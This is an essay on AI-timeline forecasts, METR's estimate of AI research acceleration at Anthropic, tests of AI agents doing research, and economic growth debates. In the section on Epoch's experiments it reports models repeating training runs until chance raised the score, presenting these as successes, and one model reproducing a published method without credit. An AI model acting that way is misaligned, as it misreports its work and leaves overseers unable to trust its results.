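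The December 2025 forecasts were later mainly because the group had built a new model. One of the forecasters wrote that the model's dates clashed with intuition, but that the intuition was probably wrong.

The next forecast revision, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), came partly from new data and partly from a changed threshold. Kokotajlo and Lifland switched to METR's revised tasks, added three new models, and shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. That cut was a judgement about what a horizon means and did not follow from any measurement.

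In August, the two new methods gave Kokotajlo dates close to the one from time horizons, and this agreement made him slightly more confident. The group said its forecasts assume AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, had a median of January 2029. Lifland's range was wide, with a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

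The November change is the largest, because a superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an Automated Coder. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland didn't expect even an Automated Coder until 2030. Less than three months later, both thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues name a METR report as the biggest single reason for the change.

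### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

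The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark scores into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of METR's assessment, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

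Whether AI progress appears to be accelerating also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with the Mythos model and no change in the underlying rate. That reading is much harder to defend when the latest internal models are included, but outsiders can't repeat the measurement because they don't have access to those models.

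METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought that other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. A rough check gives the same answer. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives a factor of 1.7.

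Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and internal forecasts among the missing material. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose where it had relied on redacted evidence.

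Readers can see a benchmark trend that supports the twofold acceleration, although the result varies with the method. The 80% share rests on evidence that Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes as redacted. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't read the full version. The 1.7-fold figure depends on both numbers, so nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check it properly.

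There is some reason to trust METR's judgement here. It took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of the company's models for the work. Anthropic's public estimate was also lower than METR's, even though a company about to sell shares might want investors to think it was accelerating. In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

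The estimate surprised the AI Futures Project. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. The new figure is also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the scenario's measurable predictions had generally been coming true more slowly than it described. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in their model but couldn't firmly conclude what had gone wrong.

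A result with less than a 4% chance under a model is evidence against the model, but also some evidence against the measurement. At the bottom of METR's range, progress would be 1.3 times as fast, with AI accounting for a factor of about 1.24. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so a figure that low would have surprised few people. METR's central estimate is still the best available, but forecasts based on it should allow for a much smaller speed-up.

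### From a speed-up to a date

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Estimated date |
| --- | --- |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
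| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |

The five methods agree to within about sixteen months, but they share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The figures on automation and the self-reported speed-ups come from Anthropic, and METR's estimate describes progress at the same company. If Anthropic had an unusually good year, or if its staff exaggerate, several of these dates would be too early.

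The February date comes from a model that had just failed a test. Lifland and colleagues kept only the existing simulations that matched METR's result and looked at when those reached the milestone. This is a sensible way to update a model if its structure is right and only its parameter values are uncertain. It works less well if the structure is wrong, because it then selects simulations that reached the right speed-up for the wrong reasons. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date became later.

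Cotra estimated how much research labour must grow for overall progress to double in speed. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so software progress alone must be about two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in the formula above, labour must grow by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas have also become harder to find because researchers are using them up faster. Her final estimate, which is very uncertain, is that labour must grow about tenfold, close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally.

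Cotra compares a tenfold increase in research labour to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from hiring ten times the staff, because large teams spend time coordinating and repeat each other's work. She expects better models to speed researchers up further, and the simplest extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

That compounding is demanding by her calculation, because doubling the pace of software progress again would take another fourfold increase in labour, plus more to offset new ideas getting harder to find, unless computing power for experiments grew faster too. A few months of improvement in the models might supply that much labour. METR's public evidence doesn't establish that it will, and the most directly relevant analysis of bottlenecks is redacted.

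### AI agents working alone

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could handle an entire research project. They took the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write its own paper on each question, with \$3,000 to spend on the model. It also had computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors graded the results.

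The agents did all the engineering without help, but the human authors gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and then tested ideas on small or artificial datasets. AI reviewers rejected every draft over dozens of rounds, often for the same reasons the human authors later gave, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

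Two papers are a tiny sample, and the researchers who scored the submissions knew that AI had written them. Still, they had spent months on the same questions, and scores this low are hard to explain by bias. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. In the paper's technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each AI could use 3,000 hours on specialised AI chips but had no internet access. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after an adjustment for its slower training, and appeared to copy older methods. Fable's technique produced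 no gain.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and then wrote up the results as if they had succeeded. Fable's notes described the extra runs as a way "to fish for better checkpoints". AI saves less labour as a result, because people have to check everything it reports.

Newer models also fell short, even though they had probably seen the original paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the published technique, without acknowledging its source. The models therefore also had trouble carrying out an idea they already had. Owen and Bye stress, however, that models would have scored far worse a year earlier.

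Epoch has also tested AI on its staff's ordinary work, including planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch expects of human work. In an earlier, smaller trial, AI failed every task that a senior Epoch researcher tried to hand over.

These failures don't contradict METR's result, since AI can speed up a team without being able to replace it. METR itself found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". But the failures do make Cotra's tenfold figure harder to believe. If AI made part of a researcher's work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, that part would have to be 90% of the work for a tenfold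 speed-up. Choosing questions and judging results could then take up at most a tenth of a researcher's time, unless AI is also speeding up those tasks. At the bottom of METR's range, Cotra's method requires only about a twofold increase in labour, which is easier to reconcile with agents that are good at engineering and poor at research.

The experiments count most against the February 2027 estimate. In a typical run behind that date, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested clearly didn't, though Anthropic's newest internal models may be better. However, in August Halstead mentioned preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched experts' research taste, but on tasks with checkable answers, where AI tends to do best.

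### Why Toby Ord expects a longer wait

Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he considers one credible. In an interview with the podcaster Wiblin (2026), he said much depends on what kind of research AI still needs. If small changes to current systems are enough, AI could find them by trying many variations and keeping whatever works, and progress could become explosive. But AI may also need rare new ideas, such as building intelligence from networks of simple units, and no one has shown that models can produce them.

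Ord's doubt applies to the assumption, in the model at the start of this section, that research effort rises with $A$. If the scarce input is a kind of idea that AI can't supply, more capable AI adds little useful research effort, so AI progress doesn't speed up further AI progress. The failed research projects support him to some extent. AI's success in mathematics only partly counts against him, because he accepts that AI can prove impressive theorems but argues that people still choose which questions are interesting and create the theories in which to ask them.

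Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, by which he means systems capable of taking over the world and of making science and technology advance at least twice as fast as before. This is a much higher bar than a superhuman AI researcher, so part of the gap between 2038 and 2027 is a difference in definition. He also expects a newly trained superintelligent system to resemble a brilliant graduate who still has to learn practical skills. He thinks it might take anywhere from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. Ord was interviewed on 2 July 2026, four months before METR published its estimate, and said even then that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

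## What economists argue, and what economic data show

An AI that could do a researcher's job would still need laboratories, electricity and people willing to use what it discovered. Economists who study growth pay close attention to such requirements, and many expect AI to change the economy later and less than AI developers expect. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of this disagreement to "weak links", the tasks that limit output however well the other tasks are done.

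### How one slow task holds back the rest

Suppose that making a product requires two tasks. Let $x$ and $y$ be how much of each task gets done, and let output be

$$Y = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{x} + \dfrac{1}{y}}$$

If $x$ and $y$ both start at 1, output is 1. Suppose AI takes over the first task and does more and more of it. Output rises to 1.82 when $x$ reaches 10, and to 1.98 when $x$ reaches 100. Even if $x$ grows without limit, output stays below 2, because the second task hasn't sped up.

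The formula leaves out the people who used to do the first task. If they all move to the second task and double $y$, the limit rises from 2 to 4, which is a much bigger gain but happens only once.

Economists describe this using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a plentiful input can replace a scarce one. It is 0.5 in the formula above. When it is below one, the scarce input eventually limits output. When it is above one, the plentiful input can replace the scarce one, and growth can keep accelerating.

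Computing is the usual example of an input that became plentiful without raising productivity in proportion. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

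The obvious reply is that AI may learn the second task too. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model an economy with many tasks, in which machines take over a growing share. Suppose that machines are so plentiful that their tasks no longer hold anything back, and that all the workers move to the tasks that remain. With an elasticity of 0.5, the model then gives these limits:

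| Share of tasks that machines do | Limit on output, compared with no automation |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 times |
| 90% | 100 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times |
| 100% | No limit |

The last few tasks therefore matter far more than the first half. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks every year, the limit rises by about 2% a year, which is close to ordinary American growth. Automation could continue at this pace indefinitely without growth speeding up. Growth accelerates only if that percentage rises or machines take over every task.

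Once machines do everything, output is proportional to the amount of capital, $Y = AK$, and its growth rate is

$$g_Y = g + sA - \delta$$

where $g$ is the growth rate of $A$, $s$ is the share of output that people reinvest and $\delta$ is the rate at which capital wears out. If $s$ is 25% and $\delta$ is 5%, then $sA - \delta$ is 5% when $A$ is 0.4 and 15% when $A$ has doubled to 0.8. Growth keeps accelerating as technology improves, though output stays finite on every date. If machines also do all the research, output can reach infinity at a finite date.

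Aghion and colleagues also give reasons why even full automation might not lead to an explosion. Good ideas may run out, like fish in a pond, and AI would replace the fishermen "but it would not change what is in the pond". Physical laws also limit some essential processes. For example, thermodynamics limits the efficiency of any heat-driven power plant, however clever its designer.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. If AI continues that historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI instead automates the whole economy as fast as the computer industry has automated itself, incomes become infinite around 2060.

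The same weak links are compatible with almost no acceleration or with a singularity within 35 years, depending on how fast automation proceeds. The historical evidence on that speed is shaky, because Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year. They call this a "heroic measurement". Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even the faster scenario, in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, is too slow. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because they expect automation to come sooner.

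### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year, worked out what the data should look like before one, and checked official statistics for those signs. His model combines slow-growing labour with fast-improving "information capital", such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1.25 and the capital gets 10% more productive each year, growth in the model becomes extremely fast after about 70 years.

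The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates some of these tests every month. The table compares the original results with evidence up to July 2026.

| Sign to look for | Why it would appear | Result in 2017 | Evidence since |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital readily replaces labour | Otherwise scarce labour limits output | Ambiguous: elasticity close to 1 | Leans negative: a 2025 estimate is 0.4–0.5 |
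| Productivity growth rises | Machines improve ever faster | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s | Still negative: no break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Machines do more of the work | Weakly positive | Still positive |
| Capital grows faster than output | Machines pile up | Negative | Economists disagree about which way it should move |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Investment goes where progress is fastest | Weakly positive | Somewhat more positive |
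| Productivity jumps in industries that use computers | Statistics may miss how much the computers have improved | Negative | No regular estimates |

Two of the six tests came out positive, and both implied that a singularity was far away. Nordhaus extended the recent rise in capital's share in a straight line and estimated that it would reach 80%, the level at which growth takes off in his model, around 2100. The test based on information capital implied a wait of more than a century. He also tested whether consumers were moving their spending towards the products that get cheaper fastest. On the whole they weren't, and the changes in their spending slowed growth by about 0.1% a year.

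Newer data change three of the rows. The 2025 estimate of the elasticity, by an economist whom Jones and Tonetti cite, is evidence against a singularity, but an elasticity measured while people still do many tasks may not hold once AI can take over those tasks. In 2017, computing equipment's share of the capital stock was shrinking even as software grew, but that share has since recovered to its level of the early 2000s. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has dropped the test of capital against output because the ratio could move in either direction. In the equation for a fully automated economy, output per unit of capital is $A$, which rises, so capital would eventually fall relative to output.

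The lab has added several indicators of its own, including energy use and interest rates. Interest rates matter because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. Of the twelve indicators, the lab rates two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and it concludes that overall there is "no decisive evidence". Interest rates moved from neutral to mild between two versions of the tracker.

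The two indicators rated strong are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, both of which have been rising for years. The lab compares each indicator with the level its trend had reached in 2010, so a series that keeps rising at its old pace will eventually count as strong evidence. This makes the two strong ratings less impressive. Output growth and productivity growth, the most direct signs of an economic singularity, are both rated neutral.

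Nordhaus's dates have the opposite weakness, because they extend the trend in capital's share as a straight line, and a singularity would make that share accelerate. The tests are good evidence that explosive growth hasn't begun, but they can't show that it is a century away.

### Harder ideas, spent inventions and slow adoption

Some economists think growth is more likely to slow than to explode. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the pace of progress in several fields with the number of researchers in each. Keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The exponential trend that Kurzweil extended into the future therefore depended on a research effort that grew almost as steadily.

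Their estimates imply that, for the American economy as a whole, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 25%. If the number of human researchers stops growing, progress should slow. But the finding can also support a forecast of faster growth, because if progress depends on ever more researchers, AI systems that could do research would be extremely valuable.

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that electricity, running water, the car and other great inventions transformed daily life between 1870 and 1970 in ways that can't happen twice. A house, for example, can get running water only once. Nordhaus's data fit this account. American productivity growth rose from the late nineteenth century to the 1950s and has been much slower since 1970.

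Gordon explains persuasively why growth slowed after 1970, and the computer restored the earlier pace only briefly. But his argument doesn't rule out a later invention that matters as much as electricity or plumbing did. Unlike them, a machine that could do any job could also help invent whatever came next.

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect comes from Daron Acemoglu of MIT. According to Jones and Tonetti, he calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the savings on each one. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points a year.

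Acemoglu calculated his figure when the best models could complete only tasks that take a person a few minutes, so we can infer little from it about systems that can complete tasks that take a day or more. But it still looks reasonable as a description of AI's effect on national productivity so far.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may eventually transform the economy but expect it to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. Organisations, laws and habits slow the later steps, and better models do little to speed them up. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took decades.

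Use of AI at work was limited in 2025, and adoption was slow compared with progress in the models. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* puts the share of American work hours that involved generative AI at 5.7% by the middle of the year, and only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day. Still, Todd notes that most forecasters had expected just 4% by the end of 2025.

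Slow adoption matters much less for when a superhuman AI researcher arrives, because AI developers can use a new model in their own research before they release it.

### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that if AI can replace workers in general, standard growth theory points towards explosive growth, which they define as more than 30% a year. Their first argument, similar to Alexander's, is that AI could restore the old feedback between output and ideas.

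If an economy doubles its capital, including its AI workers, its output doubles. It also does twice as much research, which eventually makes it about 25% more productive, according to an estimate from Bloom and his co-authors. Output is then 2.5 times its original level, so the next doubling of capital comes sooner. Ideas get harder to find in this calculation, but not fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. This holds even if doubling all the capital raises output by only about 60%.

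Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument is that AI could speed up growth even without new ideas. They estimate that computer hardware with the processing power of a human brain cost about \$15,000 in 2023. If AI software used that hardware as efficiently as a brain does, and each system were as productive as an average American worker, the economy could grow by more than 30% a year while reinvesting a fifth of its output, a share that many countries already save.

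The weakness is the word "average", because a large part of the workforce cooks, builds, drives or cares for people, and the \$15,000 covers chips and electricity but no robot body. If robots cost several times as much as the chips that run them, the economy would have to reinvest a much larger share. Cheap AI without robots would also bring back the bottleneck from the two-task example.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even by the end of this century. They report that Tom Davidson, who wrote Coefficient Giving's study, gave a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) cites an estimate from work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh that growth would rise to about 18% a year, and wages would collapse, if AI automated all work within 20 years.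 Even economists who take explosive growth seriously mostly describe it as a possibility for this century, without naming a year.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper written for Anthropic's research institute, describes three scenarios for the United States up to 2030 but gives no probabilities for them.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
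| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 120% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital's share of income | 41% | 44% | 55% |
| Unemployment among office and professional workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

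Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work that people do with AI, which is 4%, 12% or 30%, depending on the scenario. Without AI, GDP would grow by 2% a year, and the modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to that.

The extreme scenario uses an elasticity of 0.5, the same as the two-task example, and Charles Jones co-wrote both this paper and the one on weak links. Economists who believe in bottlenecks can therefore accept growth of 15% a year, at least for a while. If AI takes over a third of all work within a few years, output rises a lot, even though the remaining tasks still limit it. Whether growth stayed that high would depend on how quickly AI took over the rest.

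The model can't produce a singularity in any of the scenarios. It leaves out advances in robotics and some of the ways better research would speed up automation, and AI's help with discovering ideas adds less than 1% to productivity by 2030. If AI speeds up AI research, the extreme scenario could be too slow. But the model also leaves out financial crises and the fall in spending that could follow mass unemployment, either of which could make it too optimistic.

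For his test of capital's share of income, Nordhaus measured a rise of about half a percentage point a year. In the extreme scenario, the share rises by 15 points between 2026 and 2030, or nearly four points a year, which would bring his date of 2100 forward by decades.

Korinek and colleagues entered US adults' answers into the model, and the median result was 5.3% growth in 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists and other experts for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The economists' median forecast was much lower, at 2.5% a year through 2030, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. These economists were confident that AI would become far more capable, but pointed out that electrification, cars and personal computers had taken decades to have their full effect.

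Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about when it would arrive. Agreeing on a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would therefore not settle most of the dispute about growth.

### What the data show so far

By late 2026, AI had not had a large effect on GDP or employment, despite rapid growth in its capabilities and its developers' revenue. Productivity is the most disputed figure. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.9% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a fund manager's commentary.

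Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, sees this improvement as the start of something larger. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, Fortune, 2026) reports the view that productivity follows a "J-curve". Firms first spend time and money reorganising around a new technology, which makes them look less productive, and they see the benefits later. The article also quotes an economist at Capital Economics who noticed that output in information and communications had risen while employment there fell.

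GSFM suspects that AI had little to do with the 2025 rise in productivity. Companies hired few people that year while GDP kept growing, so output per hour rose automatically. Much of that GDP growth came from spending on data centres, which need few workers. This spending adds to GDP whether or not anyone finds the AI useful.

Korinek and colleagues use figures for mid-2026 that support the cautious reading. They estimate that AI could affect 14% of work and that people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. If AI made that work 35–57% more productive, it would have raised national productivity by roughly half a percent in total over several years. That can't account for much of a 2.9% rise in one year. The 14% estimate is deliberately low, but it would have to be several times too low to change the conclusion.

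The effect on jobs is clearest among young workers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) compares payroll data for occupations more and less exposed to AI. Overall employment in the two groups has differed only modestly since ChatGPT launched, but among workers aged 22 to 25, who made up 7.4% of the sample, it has diverged noticeably between the most and least exposed occupations. The pattern also appears where people use AI to automate tasks, but not where they use it as an aid. This fits the idea that AI is replacing some junior staff, but technology firms also overhired during the pandemic, and their later cuts would have hit some of the same jobs.

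Economists who expect small effects can point out that AI is spreading through the economy in the ordinary way and that nothing in the national accounts looks unusual. Those who expect large effects reply that the early stage of a transformation would look like this. Korinek and colleagues accept that the data fit both readings, because all three scenarios in their model start from the same position in mid-2026 and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027.

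Output may also be a poor measure of AI's effects. Coey (2025) argues that living standards could rise enormously while measured growth stagnates. If AI made legal advice and medical diagnosis nearly free, people would spend a smaller share of their income on them, and measured growth would increasingly reflect whatever remained expensive. AI could also be dangerous even if growth were slow. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits but hasten its risks, because someone who uses AI to damage one essential part of the economy can do great harm to the rest.

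Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two should show how quickly AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains are growing. If Lifland and colleagues are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, it will arrive before anyone can use growth figures to distinguish the extreme scenario from the modest one.

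## The case that the date depends on effort, and the case that it is fixed

Most of the forecasts so far estimate when a milestone will arrive if nobody sets out to change the pace. Ben Goertzel has argued since 2006 that such forecasts leave out the most important factor, how hard people try. In 2025 the three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, argued that physics and economic incentives have already determined which technologies people will build and in what order. The two positions disagree more about whether anyone could refuse the outcome than about the date.

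### Goertzel's ten years

Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" in 2006, when he was at Novamente, a company trying to build general intelligence. He returned to the idea in a 2010 essay, *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really, Really Try*, and gave a 2014 book the same title.

The essay starts from Kurzweil's date of 2045. Goertzel accepts it as the most likely date if people go on making an ordinary effort, but he thinks the singularity could come sooner. Kurzweil's calculation supports Goertzel because it includes yearly spending on computing, which Kurzweil assumed would rise, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. If computing per dollar doubles every year, spending ten times as much buys any given amount of computing a little over three years sooner.

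Buying more computers wouldn't have been enough, though. To have 2045's computing power in 2020, the world would have had to spend about 34 million ($2^{25}$) times as much. Goertzel's argument therefore holds only if the main obstacle is software, which a small group might conceivably write.

He also argues that companies and governments funded AI for particular tasks but put very little money into software for general intelligence. If a problem is neglected, a small amount of extra money may make a large difference. But funders may have neglected this one because they looked at it and saw nothing worth funding. Goertzel was running a project of this kind, so he was hardly a neutral judge.

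Goertzel concludes from these premises that a concentrated effort could succeed in ten years or less. The number ten doesn't follow from the premises and is a guess about how long an unsolved problem would take. He was also inconsistent about when the ten years began. The New Atlantis (2009) reported from that year's Singularity Summit that he now counted only seven years left, although his original estimate had assumed that people really tried. If the ten years start only when the effort does, there should still have been ten left after three years without it.

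The remaining premise is that believing in an early singularity helps to bring one about. Goertzel illustrates it with a true story about George Dantzig, who arrived late to a statistics class at Berkeley in 1939 and copied two problems from the blackboard, thinking they were homework. He found them harder than usual and handed in his answers some days later. The problems were famous and unsolved, and his solutions became his doctoral thesis. He might never have tried to solve them if he had known what they were.

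Dantzig's story shows that a problem's reputation can put off people who are able to solve it. But his problems happened to be within reach of one gifted student. If the lecturer had written the Riemann hypothesis on the board instead, Dantzig would have been just as confident and got nowhere. People don't usually retell the stories of students who mistook an open problem for homework and failed. Believing that a problem can be solved can bring more people and money to it, but that shortens the wait only if the problem is unsolved for lack of attempts.

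### Yudkowsky's plan for 2010

Six years before Goertzel's talk, Eliezer Yudkowsky had gone further in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), which set out a plan that a handful of people could start. He called it an "interventionist timeline", meaning it describes how to change the future instead of predicting it. For each technology he estimated a baseline, the date it would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and no other major technology on his list came first. His baselines were about 2010 for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI and 2040 for copying human minds into computers.

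Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to a war that could kill everyone, and he wanted a superhuman AI to exist before then. AI therefore had to arrive at least ten years before its baseline date. He thought this was feasible because AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to speed up, whereas copying minds was too far behind to be ready in time. He estimated that about \$100,000 would start the project and \$300,000 would keep it going for three years, and he expected to need far more later.

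The word "singularitarian" came from the same circle. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, Mark Plus coined it and Yudkowsky gave it a more specific, activist meaning. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defines a singularitarian as someone who wants people to create a greater-than-human intelligence and works to that end. The goal is personal, so a singularitarian would carry on alone if all the others died.

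In the same document, Yudkowsky argued that if humanity survived, someone would create such an intelligence sooner or later, whatever the safeguards. He saw no point in delay, because people alive at the time would die of old age while they waited, and a ban would push the work towards rogue states and terrorists. So he treated the event as nearly inevitable, but did not treat its date as fixed.

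Yudkowsky's plan also includes a rule he called Clemmensen's Law. The rule is that moderate changes to the existing system are unlikely to move the date by much, and radical changes will probably delay it by causing upheaval. He took this as a warning against getting drawn into politics. The rule is hard to reconcile with his hope that a project starting with two or three programmers could bring AI forward by a decade.

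The target year passed without a superhuman AI or the nanotechnological war. Yudkowsky later came to believe that such an AI would probably kill everyone, and in September 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He still thinks people can change the date, but he now wants them to delay it.

Yudkowsky may have had more influence than the failed plan suggests. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI, by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding. Altman was partly teasing an opponent, and nobody can measure the effect. If Altman was right, Yudkowsky's writing brought the date forward after Yudkowsky had stopped wanting it to come sooner.

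### What happened when the money came

Goertzel's ten years ended in 2016, 2020 or 2024, depending on whether they are counted from the talk, the essay or the book. There was no singularity by any of those dates, but he also never got the concentrated effort he had asked for. He had predicted what would happen if people made that effort, so the missed dates are weak evidence about whether he was right.

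The money did arrive eventually. In their 2009 survey, Goertzel and his co-authors had asked the experts how "massive funding" of \$100 billion a year for research on general intelligence would change their dates. *Fears over \$828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) gives the capital spending that four companies plan for 2026 alone:

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
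| --- | --- |
| Amazon | About \$220 billion |
| Alphabet | Up to \$205 billion |
| Microsoft | About \$170 billion |
| Meta | Up to \$145 billion |

Together they could spend \$740 billion. Much of this money pays for serving customers, and some of it has nothing to do with AI, so the comparison with 2009 isn't exact. But the share that supports developing more capable AI is still far larger than Goertzel could have hoped for.

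The money went mostly into data centres for large neural networks, which Goertzel had dismissed as a route to general intelligence, and not to a dozen small teams of the kind he wanted funded. His own approach combined several methods in one system. If a donor had given such teams a billion dollars in 2010, much of it would probably have gone on designs that still haven't produced general intelligence. Progress in AI sped up as the effort grew, which supports Goertzel's view that effort matters. His ten-year estimate looks weaker, because it depended on funders knowing what to pay for.

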